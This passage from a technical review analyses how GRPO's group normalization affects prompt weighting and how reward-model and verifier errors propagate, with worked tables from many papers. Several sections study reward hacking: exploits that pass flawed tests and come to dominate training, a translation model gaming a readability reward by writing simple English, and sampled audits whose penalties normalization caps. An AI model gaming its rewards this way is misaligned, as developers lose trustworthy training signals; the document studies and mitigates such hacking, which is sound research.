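Real groups are small, and many are silent: their responses are all right or all wrong, so they contribute nothing with or without the division. The probability of a silent group is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G .$$

If all the responses sampled for a prompt get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. With pass/fail rewards and $G=8$ responses per prompt, the probability of this is about 66% for a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time and less than 1% for one that it solves half the time.

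The division also has less effect on the balance between prompts when groups are small. In groups of two, every group that is not silent has one right and one wrong response, so the division doubles every update and leaves the balance unchanged. In groups of eight, the standard deviation of a group that is not silent lies between 0.33 and 0.5. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division can then change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.5.

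Averaging Bay and Yearick's formula over all possible groups gives the actual balance between a medium and a hard prompt.

| Group size | Silent groups at $p=0.05$ | Push at 0.5 relative to push at 0.05, mean-centring only | The same ratio with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 66% | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 44% | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 4% | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Very large | 0% | 5.3 | 2.3 |

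At a group size of eight, which is common in the experiments below, dividing rewards by their spread produces less than half the shift that the large-group formula predicts. Results from small groups may therefore be weak evidence about training with 64 responses per question, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

Sampling too few responses per prompt also causes the bias that Yang and colleagues found in groups with both correct and incorrect answers, where correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. The bias almost disappears when the success rate $p$ is near 0.5. By their approximation, the average error is about 0.006 for groups of eight at a success rate of 40%.

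Yang and colleagues prove that the bias remains after standardization, where, unlike under mean-centring, it affects the average update. A correct response to a prompt with a 5% success rate should get a standardized advantage of 4.36, but in a group of eight it can get no more than $\sqrt7$, or 2.65. The prompt's average push is 54% of its large-group value, compared with 93% for a prompt with a 50% success rate. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of the large-group value would take 69 responses for the hard prompt and 11 for the medium one. Whether to correct the shortfall depends on whether the large-group weighting is desirable.

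### How common silent groups are

Bay and Yearick estimated the share of silent groups on realistic problems using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that lists the success rate of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts at each. They estimated that 44% of groups would be silent with groups of eight, and 17% with groups of 64. The model's measured success rate was exactly 0 or 1 on 11% of the problems. If those are the true rates, these problems would produce no signal at any group size.

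Dividing rewards by their spread raises the calculated share of the total pressure that comes from prompts with a success rate below 10% or above 90%. The share rises from 13.9% to 24.7% with very large groups, but only from 14.3% to 17.0% with groups of eight.

The share of silent groups changes as the policy improves. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using groups of eight responses. The share rose from about 40% to 69%, even though they had removed problems that a reference model never solved and drawn equal numbers from five difficulty levels. Meanwhile, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%.

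The PAPO method distinguishes between responses in a group even when all of them are correct. A second language model grades the reasoning in each correct response, and PAPO standardizes these grades among the correct responses and adds them to the ordinary advantage. This kept the share of responses with zero advantage at about 44%, and accuracy reached 51.3%.

The comparison doesn't show that silent groups caused the decline under GRPO, because the grades also add new information about the quality of the reasoning. Tan and colleagues also tested other signals and found that filling silent groups helps only if the added signal is a good one. When they replaced the grades with random numbers, the policy did worse than with plain GRPO. When they rewarded length among correct responses, accuracy rose briefly to 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%.

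### Discarding silent groups

*DAPO* (2025) keeps the division by the standard deviation but accepts a group only if it contains at least one right and one wrong response. It keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full, a procedure known as dynamic sampling. Each step then uses more informative groups, but the algorithm throws away some of the responses it generates.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling favours prompts of medium difficulty, since hard prompts rarely pass the filter. With groups of eight, 34% of groups pass at a success rate of 5%, against 99% at 50%. But GRPO has the same imbalance, because a group whose rewards are all the same contributes nothing to the batch. If the replacements come from the same pool of prompts, dynamic sampling increases the total signal per batch without changing the average balance between prompts.

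The balance does change if the algorithm replaces a group whose rewards are all equal by redrawing for the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. With groups of eight and rewards divided by their spread, the medium prompt then pushes only 1.3 times as hard as the one at 5%, instead of 3.9 times. Getting a mixed group takes an average of three draws at a success rate of 5% and about 13 at 1%. *Reinforce-Ada* also aims to get a signal from hard prompts by adapting the number of samples to the prompt.

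More signal per batch does not guarantee a better model. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling with groups of eight responses required much more computation and did not improve accuracy. The paper suggests that DAPO may remove the correct responses to a prompt and keep the worse ones, but that can't be the reason if the implementation follows DAPO's rule, which keeps or discards all the responses in a group together.

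### Is the extra weight a bias?

Liu and colleagues regard the extra weight on easy and hard prompts as an error, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. The stated goal is to maximize the expected reward averaged over prompts, and its gradient does not involve dividing by the standard deviation. They note that reinforcement learning commonly normalizes advantages over a whole batch instead. Every prompt in the batch then has the same divisor, so the prompts' relative weights don't change. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division.

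It also removes a second division, unrelated to difficulty, in which GRPO divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. Under that division, a wrong response of 4,000 tokens gets only a quarter of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens gets, which encourages long wrong answers.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which removes both divisions at once, and compared the results on five benchmarks. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. These are the changes expected from the length correction, so the experiment gives little evidence about the difficulty weighting.

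In the paper's best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), up from 16.7% before training. It solved 13 of the 30 problems instead of five. Because there is no matching run with GRPO, this result doesn't show that the original weighting produces a worse model. The argument about the objective is sound, but it doesn't show that either.

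Bay and Yearick used a simulation to isolate the effect of the division. They simulated 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own single parameter and a starting success rate taken from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Redrawing silent groups was faster still, but required 3.5 times as many samples.

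This result partly reflects faster training overall. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is never above ½, so dividing by it at least doubles every update unless a smaller step size compensates. The simulation also couldn't show whether progress on hard prompts hurts performance on others, because the prompts shared no parameters.

### The curvature argument

Ge and colleagues defend the division as a way to choose the step size. Their argument rests on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, a large step can overshoot, so a standard rule makes the step size inversely proportional to an upper bound on the curvature. In their model, the curvature of a prompt's success probability is at most

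$$4X^2\,p(1-p),$$

where $X$ measures the size of the features that describe the responses. Prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 have low curvature and can tolerate larger steps.

This bound suggests dividing by the variance, $p(1-p)$, whereas GRPO divides by its square root, the standard deviation. The two differ because a step changes $p$ and thus the curvature. Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature is at most $\tfrac52X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ throughout the region a GRPO step can reach, which matches dividing by the standard deviation.

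Their main theorem compares guaranteed rates of convergence under strong assumptions:

- Each prompt has exactly one correct response.
- The log-odds between any two responses are a linear function of the parameters.
- The algorithm knows the exact gradient and variance.
- An update for one prompt has no effect on any other prompt.

Under these assumptions, the division multiplies the guaranteed bound on the gradient by 2.5 times the average standard deviation. The guarantee improves if that average is below 0.4, which is the standard deviation for a prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80%. If the policy solved every prompt about half the time, the division would make the guarantee worse.

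The theorem compares upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound on the remaining gradient doesn't necessarily mean faster training. It also measures progress by how small the gradient becomes, but the gradient is small both when a prompt is nearly solved and when the policy almost never solves it. In practice, Ge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between reward variance and an indirect measure of curvature taken at the same point in training. Gradients from different prompts were nearly independent at first but became less so later, so the last assumption gradually failed.

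Their training experiments are more informative than Dr. GRPO's on this question, because the three methods they compare differ only in the divisor. One divides by each prompt's standard deviation, another divides by a single standard deviation for the whole batch, and the third doesn't divide. All three used groups of eight. The table gives average accuracy over three runs. The first three rows are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The last row is for a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on the problems it was trained on and averaged over three late checkpoints.

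| Test | Prompt's own standard deviation | Batch-wide standard deviation | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 97.2% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| GSM8K, hard | 87.1% | 85.3% | 84.2% |
| MATH, level 2 | 58.3% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| MATH, levels 1–5 (7B model) | 85.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |

The first two columns of results differ because of the weighting between prompts. On the smaller model, GRPO's division scores 1.1 to 2.6 points higher, although the gap on the hard GSM8K problems is not much larger than the variation between runs. On the larger model, the differences are too small to distinguish from that variation. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the model's high starting accuracy of 68%, which left few unsolved problems, and these were similar in difficulty. When they trained the larger model on harder problems, dividing scored about six points higher than not dividing on another competition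 test, but they ran each method only once.

On the 7-billion-parameter model in the table, a variant called IS-GRPO scored 87.1%, slightly better than all three. It samples prompts in proportion to their estimated standard deviation, then divides by the standard deviation as usual. In the exact version of the algorithm these two factors cancel, so each prompt's average push is again $p(1-p)$, the weighting that Dr. GRPO uses. The practical version only approximates this. IS-GRPO's one-point lead is small, but it suggests that choosing prompts that produce a signal can matter more than how heavily the algorithm weights them.

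### Other weightings

*Don't Let Gains FADE* points out that developers train a model on some problems hoping it will improve on others, so no weighting of the training prompts is correct by definition. The argument over bias assumes instead that success on the training prompts is the goal. The paper multiplies the mean-centred advantage by a function $c(p)$ of the prompt's success rate $p$ and compares choices of $c$. GRPO uses $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives prompts with success rates of 5% and 95% the same weight. MaxRL uses $1/p$, which makes the pressure proportional to $1-p$, so a prompt at 5% receives almost twice as much as one at 50%.

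Another family of weightings has a push of $p(1-p)^\alpha$, which is strongest at a success rate of $1/(1+\alpha)$. In experiments with models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, focusing on success rates between 25% and 40% gave the highest chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts. This focus favours moderately hard prompts over both easy ones and the hardest, which no symmetric weighting can do.

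Weighting can't help the hardest prompts until a correct response appears, because the algorithm multiplies the weight by zero when every response in a group fails. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a correct response. Zhou and colleagues note that the true share may be even lower, because responses from the same policy tend to fail in similar ways.

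## How errors of the reward model pass through normalization

The calculations above assume that every reward is correct, but reward models and verifiers make errors. Normalization spreads an error in one response's score to the advantages of the whole group. The harm depends on whether the error is random or systematic. A random error is unrelated to any feature the policy could learn, so it can favour a kind of response in one group and penalize it in the next. A systematic error is tied to a feature, such as length or a confident tone, and consistently favours or penalizes responses that have it.

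### Near ties

Suppose the true quality of the responses in a group has standard deviation $\sigma_q$, and the reward model adds independent errors with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. Errors then make up a share $\sigma_e^2/(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2)$ of the variance in the rewards. Neither mean-centring nor standardization changes this share, but standardization gives every group advantages of the same typical size, however large the share is. The table uses $\sigma_e=0.05$.

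| Spread of true quality | Share of variance from errors | Typical mean-centred advantage | Typical standardized advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.05 | 1 |

The responses in the last row's group are nearly tied, and their advantages are almost entirely error. Mean-centring gives this group a tenth of the influence of the group in the top row, while standardization gives the two groups equal influence. If the errors are random, standardization therefore makes training noisier, but more samples can average the noise out.

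Systematic errors are worse because their effects add up across prompts. Suppose the reward model adds 0.02 to any response with a bulleted list, and half of a group's responses have one. If the responses are otherwise equal, mean-centring gives them advantages of +0.01 and −0.01, while standardization gives them +1 and −1. If other differences between the responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average gap after standardization falls from 2 to about 0.2, which is still ten times the mean-centred gap. Standardization therefore amplifies the bias most on prompts where the responses are otherwise alike.

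Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) dropped the division for this reason in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They trained models on instruction following, writing and decision support, using a reward from 0 to 1 that combines a language model's judgments with automatic checks of explicit requirements such as word limits. They subtracted the group mean and multiplied the result by 6, a fixed factor that keeps the advantages at roughly their usual size.

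To test this choice, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the division, keeping the other settings the same. The two runs improved equally at first. Later, the run without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on IFEval, a separate test of instruction following. The timing fits the explanation, because responses to the same prompt become more alike as the policy improves. But a fixed factor also makes the updates shrink as the rewards become more similar, much like a decreasing step size, which alone could help. They ran each version only once.

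Weng and colleagues also measured how unstable such rewards are by scoring the same responses ten times, using 100 prompts with 16 responses each. When only the language model did the scoring, the sign of a response's advantage flipped 18.6% of the time, so training would have made the same response more likely under one scoring and less likely under another. Adding the automatic checks reduced this to 11.8%. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign of an advantage, but it does change its size, and therefore how much a wrong sign affects training.

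Near ties also cause problems in image generation. *Neighbor GRPO* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that when all the images in a group earn similar rewards late in training, updates can cause artefacts such as generic, averaged faces in portraits. The paper replaces the standard deviation with a different norm, which gives less weight to groups where no image stands out. However, any norm grows in proportion to the gaps between the rewards, so dividing by it still cancels the size of those gaps.

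GRPO implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This reduces the effect of near ties only if the constant is about as large as the reward model's error. Another remedy, which Pref-GRPO uses, is to train on win rates instead of scores.

### Outliers

Standardization does limit the damage from a single absurd score. The standardized advantages in a group sum to zero, and their squares sum to $G$. If one response has an advantage of $a$, the other $G-1$ advantages sum to $-a$, so their squares add up to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

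$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{G-1}\le G,\qquad\text{so}\qquad |a|\le\sqrt{G-1}.$$

In a group of $G$ responses, a normalized advantage cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for groups of eight and 7.94 for groups of 64. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove this bound in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* and describe its drawback. As one score grows, its advantage approaches the limit, and the advantages of all other responses approach the same value, $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$.

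In the example below, seven responses have correct scores of 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8, and the reward model gives an eighth, worthless response a score that is too high.

| Score of the worthless response | Its advantage | Advantage of the best other response | Advantage of the worst other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.60 | −1.60 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 0.21 | −0.92 |
| 10 | 2.64 | −0.28 | −0.47 |
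| 1,000 | 2.65 | −0.377 | −0.379 |

Raising the false score from 10 to 1,000 barely changes the worthless response's advantage. But at 1,000, the policy learns almost nothing about which of the other seven responses is better, and it makes all of them less likely. With mean-centring alone, the advantages of the best and worst of the seven would still differ by 0.6, but the worthless response would get an advantage of 875.

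Replacing the mean with the median doesn't solve the problem of outlier rewards. Li, Tian and colleagues prove that a method can't both limit the outlier's advantage and preserve the differences among the rest if it subtracts a stable reference point and then divides by one number for the whole group. The outlier's advantage grows without limit if the divisor stays small, and the other differences vanish if the divisor grows with the outlier.

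Their solution is to compress each reward's distance $u$ from the reference point before dividing:

$$\chi(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}} .$$

Compression hardly changes small distances from the reference point, while large ones level off at $\kappa$. With the median as the reference point and $\kappa=1$, when the worthless response in the example gets a false score of 10, the best of the other responses gets +0.61 and the worst gets −0.83. The worthless response still gets +2.50, because compression applies equally to false and deserved high scores.

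### Limits on punishment

The bound also applies to negative advantages. Suppose a verifier that uses little compute accepts some responses that exploit its weaknesses, and a better verifier uses too much compute to run on every response. A standard approach is to run the better verifier on a random sample of the accepted responses and scale up the penalty for each exploit found, so that the average reward matches that of a full check. If the developer checks a quarter of the accepted responses, the penalty for each exploit found is four times as large.

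*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation defeats this method. However large the penalty, the advantage of the caught exploit can't fall below $-(G-1)/\sqrt G$, or −2.47 in groups of eight. (This limit differs slightly from the one above because the paper uses $G-1$ in the denominator of the standard deviation.) As the penalty grows, the advantage of every other response, including exploits that the sample missed, approaches the same positive value, $1/\sqrt G$.

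In one worked example, a group contains four exploits and four ordinary failures. Without checks, the exploits' advantages contribute +0.468 to the group's average, and a full check with a suitable penalty turns this into −0.468. Checking 28% of the accepted responses and scaling up the penalty gives +0.016 on average, which nearly cancels the push toward exploits but doesn't reverse it. With mean-centring alone, the sampled penalties have the same average effect on the policy gradient as the full check.

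### One divisor for the whole batch

Another option is to divide every group's centred rewards by a single standard deviation for the batch. REINFORCE++ normalizes over the batch, and one of its variants first subtracts each group's mean. If half of the groups have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half 0.05, the batch's standard deviation is 0.36. The typical advantage is then 1.4 in the clear groups and 0.14 in the near ties, so the ratio between them is still ten to one.

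But an outlier can do more harm under batch-wide division. In a batch of 64 groups of eight, the limit on a single advantage rises from 2.65 to about 21, and one extreme score shrinks the advantages in every other group. Batch-wide division therefore suits a reward with a fixed range better than one that occasionally produces extreme values. Ge and colleagues compared the two divisors on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so their comparison provides little evidence about the effects of a reward model's errors.

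### Several rewards added together

Developers often add several rewards, such as one for accuracy and one for readability, and normalize the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculate how much each reward then influences the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}},$$

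where $\sigma_i$ is that reward's standard deviation. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 5 and 1, the correlations are 0.98 and 0.20, so the advantage almost ignores the second reward. Dividing the total by its standard deviation has no effect on these correlations. The dominance comes from adding rewards with different spreads, and mean-centring alone has the same problem.

The MO-GRPO method standardizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. With $m$ uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt m$ with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards. The developer no longer has to tune the scales by hand.

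Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a choice among 50 actions with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. All three rewards had the same best action. MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without the divisions by standard deviation and response length. In this test, the high-variance reward was the noisiest, so a large spread can mean that a reward carries little information.

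They then trained three models of about 3 billion parameters to translate from English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. In the Japanese task, readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. One model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote simple English instead of Japanese, scoring 0.99 for readability. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's.

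| Model and target language | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Japanese | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.2, Japanese | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5, Chinese | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.2, Chinese | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

MO-GRPO did best in every row, and on Llama it was the only method that improved the translations. Dr. GRPO beat GRPO in four of the five rows. This suggests that dropping the division by the standard deviation helps when the rewards are imperfect, but the improvement could also come from Dr. GRPO's different treatment of length.

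### When small differences are real

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a different experiment, which isolates the division by the standard deviation. Removing the division made the results worse. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call external software tools, with one reward from −3 to 3 for making the right call and another of 0 or 1 for using the required format. Their method, GDPO, standardizes each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, and then normalizes the sum over the batch. The table gives averages over five runs on a public tool-calling benchmark.

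| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format, probably because the correctness reward covers a range six times as wide as the format reward's. When all the responses in a group make equally good calls, only the format reward differs, and standardization turns that difference into full-sized advantages. Standardization magnifies small differences whether they are noise or, as here, a real signal. This could explain why the result differs from that of Weng and colleagues' experiment, in which many of the small differences came from an unreliable judge.

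Liu, Dong and colleagues explain GDPO's benefit differently. With two responses and two right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better response wins on one reward or both, while GDPO doubles them if it wins on both. When two responses earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second, all three advantages are zero under either method, because the separately standardized rewards in GDPO cancel exactly. This contradicts the paper's claim that GDPO can distinguish responses with equal totals in this case.

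### An easy reward can still win

Giving each reward equal influence doesn't ensure that the policy optimizes the important one. Suppose a careful solution to a problem is correct 90% of the time but too long to earn the reward for brevity, while a guess is always short and always wrong. The careful solution earns 0.9 on average and the guess earns 1, so a policy that maximizes the sum of the two rewards will guess.

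Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, for a simplified setting in which one behaviour always earns the secondary reward and another earns the main reward less reliably. If the rule for combining the two rewards treats them alike, GRPO's average updates lead to the first behaviour from any starting policy. In their calculations, the ordinary policy gradient and MO-GRPO also lead to it. Changing the normalization can't fix this, because the objective itself favours the first behaviour.

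A better solution is to give credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. In Li, Woo and colleagues' experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of problems solved within four attempts to 58%, compared with 22% when they added the rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues made the same change for a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. However, the share of responses that exceeded the limit also rose, from 2% to 29% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12% with GDPO.

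### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Rad and colleagues, whose flow equations appeared earlier, ask how many such mistakes training can tolerate. A correct response earns an average reward equal to the true-positive rate, the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. A wrong one earns the false-positive rate on average. The difference between these rates,

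$$J=\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate},$$

determines the direction of learning. In very large groups, the average standardized advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$. If $J$ is positive, the policy improves. If it is zero, the average update vanishes, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. Since $\sigma$ is always positive, the threshold is the same without the division.

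In theory, a verifier that rejects half of the correct solutions and accepts a tenth of the wrong ones still leads to a perfect policy, but more slowly. False negatives also slow the last stage of training, because $\sigma$ stays well above zero if the verifier keeps rejecting some correct answers. The error then eventually falls in proportion to $1/t$, instead of $1/t^2$ as with a perfect verifier.

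Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program's tests, then randomly flipped the result with fixed probabilities. They trained the model with GRPO for 1,410 steps, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. The table shows the share of separate validation problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

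| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. The noisy runs were still well below the clean one when training stopped, so the results don't show that noise affects only the speed of learning. The collapse at $J=-0.1$ is surprisingly complete for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, its responses may have exceeded the length limit and received zero reward, which would have lowered $J$ further.

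The two rows with $J=0.3$ differ partly because of the division by $\sigma$. On a prompt with a 13% success rate, a verifier that makes only false negatives rewards few responses, so $\sigma$ is small, while one that makes only false positives rewards most responses, so $\sigma$ is larger. In groups of eight, the average push toward correct answers is about 1.25 times as strong with only false negatives as with only false positives, whereas the two would be equal without the division.

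### Errors that repeat

Random flips in a verifier's verdicts are the least harmful kind of error for training. A wrong program that passes by chance usually fails the next time, so training doesn't favor any particular kind of wrong program. But real verifiers tend to make systematic errors. For example, a test suite that misses an edge case accepts every program that fails only on that case.

$J$ can be high despite such an error. Suppose 10% of a policy's responses are correct, 1% exploit a gap in the tests, and 89% are wrong in ordinary ways. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct responses, all of the exploits and none of the others. The false-positive rate is then 1.1%, and $J$ is 0.89. Training then eliminates the ordinary wrong answers. Once only correct responses and exploits remain, every wrong response is a false positive, and $J$ falls to −0.1.

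From then on, the exploit has the higher average reward. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of exploits to correct responses takes 46 units of time to rise from 1:10 to 10:1. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this to about ten, because nearly all the rewards are now 1, so their spread is small. The value of $J$ at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to safety unless the errors are random. Rad and colleagues' equations allow error rates to change over time, but their experiments kept the rates fixed.

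### Weighting scores by reliability

A large disagreement between two scores for the same response can serve as a warning. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns the disagreement into a reliability weight between 0 and 1. In its main test, a response keeps its full weight unless the training score exceeds the second score by more than 0.16. If the excess is 0.3, the weight drops to 0.07.

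The reliability weight has to be applied before normalization. The table compares three ways of using it in a group of eight responses, where seven have a reward of 0 and the eighth has a high reward with a reliability of only 0.01.

| Method | Advantage of the suspicious response | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|
| Standardize, then multiply by the weights | 0.026 | −0.38 |
| Use a weighted mean and standard deviation, then multiply | 0.26 | −0.04 |
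| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.01 | between −0.0014 and 0.0014 |

In the top row, the suspicious reward has already distorted the mean and standard deviation, so the other responses keep their full penalty. Weighted statistics reduce that penalty, but the weighted standard deviation shrinks along with the outlier's weight, and dividing by it partly restores the outlier's advantage. STAR-GRPO avoids this by estimating one scale for the whole batch and setting a minimum for it. It also compresses large distances and multiplies each group's advantages by a factor that shrinks as the group's average reliability falls, so a group whose scores are all doubtful produces a smaller update.

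Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GRPO and with STAR-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini provided the training reward by grading answers against written criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite provided the second score without seeing the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in the training, judged the results.

| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
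| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria that only the training judge considered met | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO earned a slightly lower training reward than GRPO and a higher score from the independent judge, as one would expect if it reduced reward hacking. But it also used scores from a second judge, which GRPO did not. The experiment doesn't include a run that averages the two judges' scores, so the gain might come from the extra judge rather than from the weighting.

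The method can only detect errors on which the two scores differ. Tian and colleagues prove that if an exploit raises both scores by the same amount, no test based on their difference can do better than chance. This matters in practice when language models are the judges, because even models from different companies can share biases, such as a preference for long answers.

### Over-optimization and the speed of training

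Over-optimization occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. It doesn't require group normalization. As Tian and colleagues recount, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it under PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling in work first released in 2022, before GRPO appeared.

Normalization can still affect how soon over-optimization begins. Dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the updates, so two runs with the same number of steps may end up at different distances from the starting policy. If quality rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its start, the faster run can look worse at the end even though both follow the same path. A fair comparison would measure quality at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, or at each run's best checkpoint.

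The experiments above mostly compare runs after equal amounts of training. The tool-calling runs all stopped after 100 steps, and the medical comparison uses the same checkpoint for both methods. GRPO had the higher training reward in the medical comparison, so it may have been further along a similar trajectory, and stopping it earlier might have narrowed the gap. None of these experiments trains PPO or RLOO on the same imperfect reward, so they don't show whether either would start to over-optimize later than GRPO.

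## Training on ranks and win rates instead of scores

Several recent methods replace the scores in a group with the order of the responses, or with win rates, the share of comparisons within the group that each response wins. The argument for doing so has three premises:

- Reward models learn from comparisons between responses.
- The order of their scores is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps.
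- An update to the policy should use only what is reliable.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for language models, and *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes it for image generation. The premise about comparisons is mostly true, but the other two premises fail when responses are nearly tied.

### What comparisons teach a reward model

A model trained on comparisons can learn how far apart two scores should be, as well as their order. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap depends on how often people agree, so a preference that 95% of them share corresponds to a gap of 2.9.

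Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, object that nothing limits these gaps. For a pair in which the first response won, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap $\Delta$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}-1,$$

which is always negative, so training keeps widening the gap. This is correct for pairs that everyone judges the same way. But if a share $q$ of the comparisons favours the first response, the last term becomes $-q$, and the widening stops at $\Delta=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. A dataset with one judgment per pair can still supply this information, because a reward model has to give similar pairs similar gaps.

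Very large gaps therefore indicate little beyond the order, because their size depends on how long the reward model was trained. Moderate gaps also indicate how strong the preference is.

### Where the order is unreliable

Ranking removes any distortion of the scale, but errors larger than the gap between two responses can still reverse their order. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the reward model orders two responses correctly 92% of the time when the true gap is 0.1, but only 56% of the time when it is 0.01.

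People also find close comparisons hard. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators judge generated videos. The annotators agreed 77% of the time when they marked single videos as pass or fail, but 55% of the time when they compared two videos. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for comparisons. Pass or fail is a coarser question, because it doesn't ask which of two good videos is better, but the result still contradicts the common claim that comparing is always more reliable than rating.

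This also undermines the premise that updates should ignore the size of the gaps. A large gap is evidence that the order is right, so ignoring gap sizes discards the best available evidence about which parts of the order to trust. Choi and colleagues write that their method amplifies "even small but reliable ordinal differences", but the method includes no way to check whether a small difference is reliable.

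### Evenly spaced advantages

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO), the method of Choi and colleagues, keeps GRPO's objective and changes only the advantage. If $\rho_i$ is the rank of response $i$, with 1 for the best, then

$$A_i=2-(\rho_i-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

In a group of eight, the advantages are always 2, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and groups of eight responses. The tasks were summarizing forum posts (the TL;DR dataset), chat (UltraChat) and following instructions. The reward model was Skywork, built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, except in the smallest model's chat run, which used QRM.

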